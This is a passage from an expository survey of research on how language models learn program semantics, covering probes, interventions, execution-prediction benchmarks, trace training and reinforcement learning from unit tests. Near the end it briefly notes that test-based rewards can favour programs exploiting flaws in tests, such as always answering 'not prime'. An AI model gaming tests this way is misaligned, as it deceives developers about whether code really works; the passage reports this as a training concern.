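Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this with a reduced version of Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The language was so small that they could control everything the model read. They kept five commands: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They removed loops and branches, so every command in a program runs exactly once. The grid is eight by eight squares, some with obstacles or markers, and `move` has no effect if an obstacle is in the way.

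They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. For each program they drew five random starting grids, ran the program on them and recorded the five final grids. Each training text consisted of the five pairs of grids, written out square by square, followed by the program. It left out the states the robot passed through in between. They trained a network with 350 million weights on these texts, starting from random values and using only next-token prediction, for about 2.5 billion tokens.

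To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of five grid pairs and had it write a program for each set. They restricted its output to valid commands and always took the most probable one. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. At the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

The model learned to write correct programs in three phases. During the first half of training it mostly repeated itself, at one point responding to every request with nine `pickMarker` commands, and about 10% of its programs were correct. In the third quarter its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct by the end of it. In the last quarter the share of correct programs rose to over 90%, while their variety hardly changed and the model's predictions of the original programs kept improving at the same rate. Jin and Rinard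 call the three phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. One would expect this order if correctness contributes little to the loss. By the end, the model's programs were shorter on average than the ones it had trained on, so it wasn't just imitating typical programs, although always taking the most probable command may explain part of the difference.

#### Looking for the robot's state inside the network

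A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from these hidden states without changing the model.

As the model wrote its programs, Jin and Rinard ran each command and recorded three facts after it: which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They trained probes to predict these facts from the model's hidden states, and scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. The simplest probe, which is linear and can only add up weighted numbers, scored 63.2%. Two neural networks with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%. In the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose together closely.

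Larger probes do better, which is a little worrying, because the hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. They worked out where the robot would have been under the altered meanings, and trained new probes to predict this from the same hidden states. If the network stores only a list of commands, the altered meanings should be as easy for a probe to learn as the real ones.

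One version swapped left and right. Suppose a robot faces east and runs `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. Normally it ends up one square east and one square south of its start, facing south. With left and right swapped, it ends up one square east and one square north, facing north. A more drastic version changed the meaning of all five commands. In that version `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left, so the same program leaves it one square north of its start, facing west.

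| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fall in every case. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents what the commands do, and that the probes' own learning does not fully explain their accuracy. The table supports this, but less strongly than the 82.3% might suggest, because only the difference between the columns is evidence. Swapping left and right lowers the largest probe's score by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard expected this gap to be small, since a probe that can recover the robot's real path only needs to mirror it.

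The harsher version produces larger gaps, but it also makes the robot's direction harder to work out from a bare list of commands, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the changed meanings and only two do under the real ones. Scores might therefore fall even if the network stored only that list. Swapping left and right doesn't make the task harder in this way, and the gap it produces was close to zero early in training and grew as the model's programs became correct. This makes the smaller gap more convincing than the larger one.

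Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was recalling results from its training texts. The training programs all had at least six commands, so no training text showed the result of a shorter program. The probes still recovered the robot's state after one to five commands. The largest probe got the position right 93% of the time after one command, 75% after five and 63% after eight. We would expect this decline if the model followed the commands one by one and made occasional errors. They also found signs of some recall for the robot's direction.

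In another check, they replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs, so that it could not work backwards from the result. For the state one command back, the largest probe still scored 82.5%, but it scored 82.4% with left and right swapped, so the cleaner of the two controls shows practically no gap. The harsher control still shows gaps of 5 to 15 points for that state.

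The probes could also predict where the robot would be after commands that the model had not yet written. Jin and Rinard take this as a hint that the model encodes what it is about to write, but the evidence is weak. Someone who knew the robot's exact present state and guessed that it would not change would score 83.9% one command ahead and 75.6% two commands ahead. The largest probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, which is worse than this guess one command ahead and only slightly better two commands ahead.

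#### What the experiment says about the Java argument

Jin and Rinard present their results as evidence against the claim that a developer must equip a learner to interpret tests. Their network learned to connect inputs, outputs and commands without being told which tokens were which. Bender and Koller's reply to the unit-test objection looks wrong on this point.

Every program in the experiment's training data came with five inputs and five outputs, so the experiment did not test the strict case, in which the model sees only code. A typical file on GitHub provides far less help. The language also lacked variables, loops and branches, which are much of what makes real programs hard to follow. A model trained on next-token prediction can therefore learn what commands do if the text contains enough evidence, but how much evidence is enough for a language like Java remains an open question.

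Recovering information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. The robot's direction could be present in the hidden states without affecting the model's choice of the next command. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings their probes had to learn, but they never changed the hidden states to see whether the model would write different commands.

### Changing the hidden states

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did make such changes. They trained a small model, with 37.8 million weights, on programs that do nothing but assign values to variables. A shortened example is:

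```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which is 8. The real programs have 17 lines, with chains of up to four assignments and many others that don't affect the answer. After training on 450,000 programs, the model gave the right number for more than 99.9% of 49,000 new ones.

To see how the model did this, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. They ran the model on a program and on a copy with a different first number, say 3 instead of 8. Then they took the hidden state of one token at one layer from the second run and put it in the same place in the first run. If the model now answered 3, that hidden state must have carried the value that determined the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer showed the value's route through the network. In many programs, the value moved along the chain from the 8 to the `b` on the right of the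 second line, then to the `q` on the right of the third, and finally to the end of the question. A handful of attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's position to another, did most of the copying.

This is much better evidence of use than a probe can give. Partway through training, the model had reached 56% by relying on simple rules, such as answering with the number in the first line, which was often right. Wu and colleagues found that the general method built on these rules and did not replace them. When the answer to a multi-step chain was in the first line, the value often went straight to the end without following the chain. So even a model that is almost never wrong can rely on shortcuts where they work. The task was also simple in that the model only had to pass values along, not calculate anything.

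Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a related task in Pythia, a family of open models trained on ordinary text. Pythia's developers published many intermediate versions of each model. The model read a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, and then had to say which task belonged to one of the names. Someone reading a program faces the same problem when looking up a variable.

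When the model gave the wrong task, a probe could often recover the right one. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore pushed the hidden state toward the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. For the fully trained model with 1.4 billion weights, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. Overall accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. After only 8,000 training steps, the same treatment slightly lowered accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

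Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that the model had the answer all along and failed to use it, because a successful push along a direction in its hidden states doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. They also use a simple example to show that a wrong choice doesn't mean the answer was lost on the way to the output. A model scores two options and picks the higher one. It always gives the first option a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model picks the first option every time, but anyone who sees the scores can tell which answer is right. When they compared probes of the final hidden state with probes of the output scores, on errors late in training, they found no clear advantage for the hidden state.

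### Evidence from larger code models

Researchers have since used these methods on models that people use for programming. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that earlier probing studies looked at artificial languages, isolated snippets or single steps of writing. It finds that linear probes can recover representations of programs from models trained as coding agents. Such models are trained on more than text prediction, so we can't tell from this result which part of their training produced the representations.

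Interventions on large models have mostly produced striking individual cases. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists several. In selected examples from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, holding certain internal features of a model at fixed values made it write insecure code or report bugs that weren't there. A 2026 study found neurons that a model uses for the same arithmetic in symbols, in words and in Python, and copying activations from one format to another corrected some of the model's errors. If a network uses the same neurons for Python and English, some of what it learns about how programs behave may come from text that isn't code.

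Such results can change substantially with the choice of metric and method, according to work cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses interventions to study how models deal with conflicting clues about what a program means. One safeguard is to also test cases where an intervention should not change the model's output. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does this for a model's judgement of whether a program is correct. It replaces a small part of the hidden state for one program with the same part from another. The model's verdict must flip if the verdicts on the two programs differ, and stay the same if they agree.

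Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, examined when an answer becomes usable inside the network. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model with about 7 billion weights, and repeated the analysis on fifteen other models. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs of six kinds, each with a single-digit result, and asked the models for that digit.

At every layer they made two measurements on the same hidden state. First, they used an ordinary probe to test whether an outside classifier could recover the right digit. Second, they gave the model the question without the program and inserted the hidden state at the same layer, so that the model's own remaining layers had to produce the digit. They also subtracted any preference for particular digits that the bare question caused.

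In the main model, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers earlier than the model's own layers, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across all sixteen models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. A researcher with only a probe would therefore have concluded that the answer was ready long before the network could use it. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because a probe can hit the right digit by luck at an early layer, although Chen, Guo and colleagues got similar results when they required it to be right two or three layers in a row. The second measurement also removes the program, which the later layers can normally still use, so it may make the answer seem usable later than it is.

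Some of the programs came in pairs with the same starting values and the same result, but one used a loop and the other wrote out each step in order. The probe could recover the answer at about the same depth for both. The difference arose later, as the model converted the answer into a form its own layers could use. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Chen, Guo and colleagues traced part of this difference, for programs with two variables, to processing in the late layers. A model can therefore process two equivalent programs differently, and give different answers, depending on how they are written.

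## How well can a model predict what a program will do without running it?

To measure how often a model correctly predicts a program's output, researchers give it a program and an input, switch off all its tools, and compare its answer with what an interpreter returns. Probes can recover parts of the program's state from inside the network, but they don't measure how often the final answer is right.

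### Exact rules and estimates

An interpreter applies the same fixed rules at every step, so its thousandth step is as reliable as its first. A language model only estimates the next token, and even a very good model is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a model writes down the program state after every step, and each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 steps in a row are right is

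0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so almost two out of three such traces would contain a mistake. With 99.99% accuracy per step, 90% of the traces would be free of mistakes, and with 99.999%, 99% would be.

Real errors are rarely independent, and some affect the final result more than others. If a program later sets a variable to a new constant, an earlier mistake about its value disappears, but if each new value depends on the old one, as in `x = x + 3`, the mistake normally lasts until the end.

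Running a program shows exactly what it does, but the program may be wrong. In *DUET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of programming problems and asked what a correct solution would return for a given input. In one method, the model wrote a program and a computer ran it. In another, the model wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps, and worked through it in words. When the generated program was correct, running it always gave the right answer, while working through the pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When the program was wrong, running it gave the right answer only 39.4% of the time. A vote between the two methods did better overall (81.6%) than running code alone (74.3%) or pseudocode alone (69.1%).

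### Getting the answer without following every step

A model doesn't always have to go through a long run step by step. Take this program:

```
x = 7
for i in range(1001):
    x = (3 * x + 1) % 10
print(x)
```

The first step turns 7 into 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10. The second turns 2 into 7. The value then alternates between 2 and 7, so it is 2 after any odd number of steps, including 1,001. Python carries out all 1,001 steps, but a person or a model that notices the pattern needs to work out only two and has far fewer chances to make a mistake. The 37% in the earlier calculation is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can achieve on long runs.

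Reasoning about a program can even show that it will never stop, which running it can't do, because a program that is still running after an hour might stop a minute later. Meta's researchers tested whether their Code World Model could predict which of 230 short Python programs would stop, when half of them never do. According to *CWM*, the model was right 37% of the time when it answered at once, which is worse than the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer, and 94% of the time when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from another developer, did equally well with reasoning. No method can settle the question for every possible program. The researchers also warn that their small, self-contained examples are weak evidence about large software projects.

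### From *Learning to Execute* to scratchpads

Neural networks were learning to predict the results of programs well before they could write useful ones. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained LSTMs, networks that update an internal memory as they read, to go through short programs character by character and produce the output. They used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with a fixed amount of memory. Even so, training worked only with a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the examples at each stage. The usual kind didn't help, so they designed their own. With it, a network learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

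By 2021, large language models could write simple programs but were poor at predicting what programs would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out that this was true even of programs that solved tasks the models could solve themselves. They attribute this partly to requiring an immediate answer, which limits the model to a fixed number of layers however long the program would run. They therefore had the model write out the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering.

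One of their test programs sets a counter to 2 and then doubles a number until the counter reaches zero. For the input 8, the scratchpad would include these states:

| Line executed | Number | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| set the counter to 2 | 8 | 2 |
| subtract 1 from the counter | 8 | 1 |
| double the number | 16 | 1 |
| subtract 1 from the counter | 16 | 0 |
| double the number | 32 | 0 |

Nye and colleagues tested a model with 137 billion weights on 200 such programs. With three worked examples in the prompt, it got 11% right when answering directly and 26.5% with a scratchpad. After fine-tuning, the scores were 20% and 41.5%. The 26.5% depends on lenient grading. The model usually gave the final value under the wrong variable name, so strict grading would have put the score near zero.

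Scratchpads didn't always help. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the model got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without. It did better with a scratchpad than without one once Nye and colleagues added training examples based on programs the model had written.

They give several reasons why writing out the steps helps. A longer program gets more computation because the model produces more tokens for it. The model can also look back at values it has written instead of holding them all in its hidden states. And writing a definite value, such as 16, removes small inaccuracies that might otherwise build up inside the network. The drawback is that if the model writes 15 by mistake, it will continue from the wrong value.

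### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

Mathematicians and computer scientists have formalized the argument that a fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute. Most language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of their input in parallel, one layer after another. A transformer with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation for each token it produces, whether the program in its input would run for ten steps or ten thousand. It can do a great deal in each round, but some calculations are hard to do in parallel because each step needs the result of the previous one.

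Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. If a widely believed conjecture is true, this class leaves out some finite-state machines, which are systems with a limited number of states and a rule of the form

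new state = rule(old state, next input)

An example is tracking which of five variables holds which value through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. The program that alternates between 2 and 7 is also a finite-state machine, but an easy one because it has a shortcut.

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much the model gains from writing intermediate steps. The number of steps that matters is relative to n, the length of the input:

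| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | at most slightly more |
| proportional to n | any finite-state machine |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

The gains come from a proof that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way the head moved. To work out the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

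Finding that earlier visit takes some care, because a transformer computes averages more naturally than sums. If the moves add up to 5, the average is 5/40 after 40 tokens and 5/60 after 60, so the same position gives different averages at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1/40 or 1/60 and forming the list (5/40, 1/40, −5/40, −1/40), or the same list with 60 in place of 40. Scaling either list to length 1 gives the same four numbers, which the model can use to recognise the position.

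The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps they write out. So in principle, a model with enough room to write could simulate any program.

These results concern idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The limits also apply only to arbitrarily long inputs. The theorems do not rule out a large model that answers correctly at once for every program that runs for up to 1,000 steps.

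Experiments with small networks show a similar pattern. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes networks with 275 million weights, trained to track variables through series of 8 to 256 assignments without writing intermediate steps. The transformers didn't fully learn series that included swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Networks that update a running memory as they read did learn them, but began to fail on longer series of swaps, some just beyond the training length and others at about ten times that length.

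### Testing current models on longer programs

CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues' benchmark of 800 short functions, became the standard test of execution prediction after 2024. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of open code models, explains that the benchmark leaves out functions with complex arithmetic or many steps. Gu and colleagues reported that the best open models predicted 44% of the outputs correctly in early 2024. By late 2025, a much newer model from Meta had reached 94%, which left little room to tell strong models apart.

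In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues published a harder benchmark with 400 cases, based on 371 Python and C++ programs, most of which are solutions to difficult contest problems. Each case has four tasks. In two of them, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. In the other two, it gives the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. The models could not run code or use any other tools.

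| Model and setting | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. Reasoning also raised the overall scores of the other two models tested both ways, DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 55 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B by about 33. These gains would be expected if written steps give a model computation that its layers alone can't provide. But each company decides what its reasoning settings do, and the researchers could not see how much text the models produced before answering.

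#### Why longer runs are harder

Errors seem to accumulate over longer runs, as in the first example of this section. Chen, Bucur and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers, each pair about a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program. The model was right only on the shorter run in 528 pairs and only on the longer run in 147.

Models do worse on the benchmark's longer cases, but the number of steps may not be the cause. Longer inputs can send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The tasks about variables inside and after the loop also use a modified program and a different answer format. After accounting for the model, the task and the source of the programs, Chen, Bucur and colleagues found no clear evidence that longer runs or more data in memory raised the error rate. However, these measures are closely related, so their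 separate effects are hard to estimate.

Shortcuts complicate the picture further. One of the contest programs comes down to this loop, shown here with different names and in a more compact form:

```
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for ch in text:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The first eight rounds add 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6 and 2 to the total. Every second round adds 2, and the rounds in between add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. The total is 1,002 + 250,500 = 251,502, which is the right answer. A model could have found it by simulating all 1,002 rounds, spotting this pattern or recognising the contest problem, and it would get the same score in each case.

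Giving a model a shortcut may not help it much. In a small pilot, Chen, Bucur and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct general rule about each of twelve difficult programs, such as a formula for how a value changes. It answered 26 of 36 questions correctly with the rules and 24 without them. When they also asked it to explain its reasoning, it answered 24 correctly both with and without the rules.

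#### A routine that almost no model could predict

The benchmark also includes 30 inputs for one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods or data through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the 120 tasks, and none of those six were about intermediate state. The other six model settings solved none. Across all models, only five more answers would have been correct if the grading had ignored spaces and line breaks at the beginning and end. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that a model that gets 93% of the benchmark's short runs right can still fail nearly every task on an ordinary program in everyday use.

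#### Overwriting, incrementing and swapping

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tested newer models on a benchmark called StateBench, which uses long series of variable assignments. Its levels differ in how much new values depend on old ones. At the easiest level, each variable is set to a constant and never changes. The next level overwrites old values with new constants. At the harder levels, assignments add an amount to a variable's current value or swap the values of two variables.

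Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that their accuracy on the two harder levels fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This fits the point about lasting errors. When a program keeps overwriting its variables, the model needs only the last assignment to each one, but when a program swaps them, a single mistake can affect everything after it.

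To measure how common such dependence is in ordinary code, StateBench counts the steps in each CRUXEval function at which a changed value could alter the final output. Many functions have very few such steps, and many have a great number. StateBench concludes that the harder kind of tracking matters for real code. CRUXEval is limited evidence for this, because a language model generated its functions and Gu and colleagues removed those with long runs.

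### Teaching a model with execution traces

Ordinary code gives a model few examples of what happens when programs run. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a paper on generating training data, gives the example of the line `x = foo(y)`, from which a model can learn what such a line looks like, but not which values `x` can take or which parts of `foo` will run. One remedy is to run many programs and train the model on records of what happened.

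Meta trained its Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights, partly on execution traces, which record a program's state as it runs. The model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion that included the traces. To make them, Meta collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them, ran them and recorded the local variables before each line. It also traced contest solutions and the tests of real software projects, and had another model retell many of the traces in plain English. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but the text now included the program states that programmers normally leave out.

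*CWM* compares four ways of getting an answer from the finished model on CRUXEval:

| How the model answers | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| gives the output at once | 66.6% |
| gives the output at once, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| writes the full trace first | 87.7% |
| reasons in ordinary language first | 94.3% |

Even after training on traces, the model still had to write out the steps. Reasoning in ordinary language worked best but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a full trace. Before reinforcement learning, the full trace had worked slightly better (87.3% against 83.3%), so later training seems to have improved the model's reasoning much more than its tracing.

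The report also lets us check the assumption that errors are independent. In the CRUXEval traces, 96.9% of the predicted states were exactly right. A step takes about 23 tokens, so an average trace has roughly 20 steps. If errors were independent, just over half of these traces would have no wrong states, yet 88% of the final answers were correct. Either the errors cluster in a few traces, or many of them don't affect the output, or both.

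Researchers are now trying to shorten traces. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes models that predict the program's state after a debugger command, for example at the next breakpoint, a line where the programmer wants the program to pause. This uses fewer tokens, but the model no longer writes out the steps in between, so it has to do more of the work in its layers. The theory and the 58.1% in the table suggest that this is where it is weakest.

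### Where the Code World Model goes wrong

In February 2026, Babak Rahmani analysed the model's mistakes in *Debugging code world models*. The model sometimes fails because its trace exceeds the limit on its output. A trace repeats information at every step, so this can happen when a loop processes a long text one character at a time. It happened in 0.8% of the CRUXEval cases and 4.1% of a set based on HumanEval, where wrong predictions were only slightly more common (4.5%).

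Most wrong predictions on CRUXEval involved text strings. To find out whether the strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani built programs that apply several functions in a row, each to the result of the one before. With numbers, lists and other types of data, the model got all 70 programs right, each with five functions. For strings, he chose functions that the model handled correctly 95.3% of the time on their own, then combined them:

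| Functions in a row | Expected with independent errors | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

Assuming independence is far too optimistic here. One likely reason is that each function makes the string stranger, so the next function's input is unlike anything in the single-function test.

Rahmani attributes the difficulty to tokenization. Suppose a program has to split the text `a-.-.b` wherever `-.` occurs. On its own, `-.` is a single token, but the longer text is tokenized as `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, which doesn't include that token. Python avoids this problem because it compares characters.

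Another experiment used programs of up to 128 lines that rearrange the values of a few variables. The model's accuracy collapsed after 64 lines. At each step of a trace, the model has to copy the next line of the program and then give the new state. It often copied the wrong line, and only a minority of failures came from applying a line incorrectly. Unlike an interpreter, which keeps an exact record of its place in the program, the model has to find its place again among many similar lines.

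When Rahmani inserted the correct line at every step, the model's final answer was right 90% of the time after 128 steps. If errors are independent, this means the model was about 99.92% accurate per step and would be right about 44% of the time after 1,000 steps. The model had become very good at single updates of this kind but would still be unreliable over long runs.

### Are writing and simulating separate skills?

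Meta's experiments with a smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, provide some of the best evidence on this question. The researchers compared the effects of adding three types of training data one after another: pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects; execution traces; and records of a coding agent working on repair tasks. Adding execution traces raised the model's CRUXEval score but not its SWE-bench Verified score.

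| Training data | CRUXEval outputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on pull requests and agent records improved software repair but hardly affected output prediction, while training on traces improved output prediction but hardly affected repair. If both tests measured the same skill, we would expect each type of data to improve both scores.

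The experiment could have missed a small benefit from traces, because SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems and, at this level of accuracy, chance can shift a score by about two percentage points either way. For the same reason, the gains of about four points from the other data are less certain than the 29-point gain from traces. Repairing software also involves much besides writing code, and the experiment didn't test whether traces help a model write short functions.

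Other studies of training on traces have had mixed results. *Debugging code world models* cites one in which training on traces of human-written functions made models worse at reasoning about code, and another, by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, in which models learned to write accurate traces but improved little at writing programs. *CWM* cites the second study as evidence that traces help with writing code. The two descriptions are compatible if the gains were real but small.

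It makes sense that skill at writing code would not always come with skill at predicting its output. A programmer can write a correct loop that adds up a million sales figures without being able to work out the total in their head. They can write the loop if they know what each line does in general, but to predict its output they have to get every value right. Programmers use both skills when they check code by working through a small example, and a model can do the same. In one example from Meta's report, the Code World Model wrote a solution to a contest problem, predicted what it would return for several short inputs, and then ran it to compare the results.

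## Is the coding skill of current models still a product of next-token prediction?

Models in 2026 still write code as GPT-3 did in 2020, by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution. GPT-3 learned these probabilities by predicting existing text. During training, developers now also run programs the model writes and make the successful ones more probable.

These two kinds of training can favour different programs. Codex's unfinished prime test, for example, was a reasonable prediction of what a GitHub file might contain, but it would get no reward if the developer rewarded only programs that pass the tests.

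### Learning from executed tests

Reinforcement learning from executed tests requires programming problems with tests, but no example solutions. One round of training works like this:

1. The current model writes several programs for the same problem.
2. A computer runs each program on the tests. A program that passes all of them earns a reward of 1. Any other program earns 0, whether it gives a wrong answer, crashes or takes too long.
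3. The training software compares each program's reward with the rewards of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that programs with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable. The changed model then writes programs for the next problems.

A common method for the comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give its formula:

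advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

Every token of a program receives that program's advantage, because the tests don't show which token was wrong. For a passing program, the adjustment is next-token prediction on text the model wrote itself, with a weight of 1.73. For a failing program, the adjustment is reversed and makes the tokens less likely, with a weight of 0.58. If all eight programs begin with the same line, the adjustments to that line cancel out, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. Only the adjustments to tokens where the programs differ remain.

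A wrong minus sign in a long program hardly affects the pretraining loss, but it can turn a reward of 1 into 0 when the reward depends on passing tests. The tests therefore measure something much closer to what programmers want than the pretraining loss does. But they can also reward a program that exploits a flaw in them.

The size of the advantages depends on how many programs in the group pass:

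| Passing programs out of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight programs fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, because no program did better than another. The method therefore depends on a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time, and pretraining supplies that model.

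Developers have several ways around this limit. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. In *CWM*, Meta's team describes 5,700 software repair tasks that its model never solved. The team added the hidden tests to the task descriptions as hints, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training.

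Another option is to give partial credit, for example by rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that this did not consistently produce better results than all-or-nothing rewards. A program can pass more tests without being any closer to correct, as when a function passes many tests for primes by answering "not prime" for every number. Partial credit did better in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where a program had to come with a proof of its correctness. Rewarding each part of the proof that checked out led to a 93.5% success rate, compared with 71.0% for all-or-nothing rewards.

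The same paper also trained a model to imitate the benchmark's finished solutions, and the model performed worse than before training. The paper's explanation is that a finished solution shows what success looks like, but not what to try next when an attempt is failing.

### Which models developers have trained this way

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Yue and colleagues call training with rewards from automatic checks the key driver behind o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs unit tests. CodeRL had already applied the idea to code in 2022, combining feedback from unit tests with a learned critic.

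After pretraining its Code World Model, Meta trained it on another 100 billion tokens of chosen examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, contest problems and software repair. On the 81,000 contest problems, a response earned 1 if it had the right format and its program passed every test within the time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise. In software repair, a change to the project earned 1 if it passed all the hidden tests. A change that failed earned 0 if it closely resembled the one human programmers had made and −1 if it didn't, so the reward still partly encouraged imitation of human code.

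Meta also left out the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. In the example with eight programs, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25. Another change limited how far a single update can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by 25% or fallen by 20% since the model wrote the program, the update stops pushing it further in that direction.

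In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance researchers started from Seed-OSS-36B, a base model with 36 billion weights. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 contest problems, with 32 attempts per problem. They tested it on AetherCode, a set of 456 problems from leading programming competitions.

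#### How much the models improved

With one attempt per problem, the ByteDance model solved about 20% of AetherCode after the imitation stage and about 38% after reinforcement learning. Its answers also became longer, and accuracy rose during training roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. As with scratchpads, part of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

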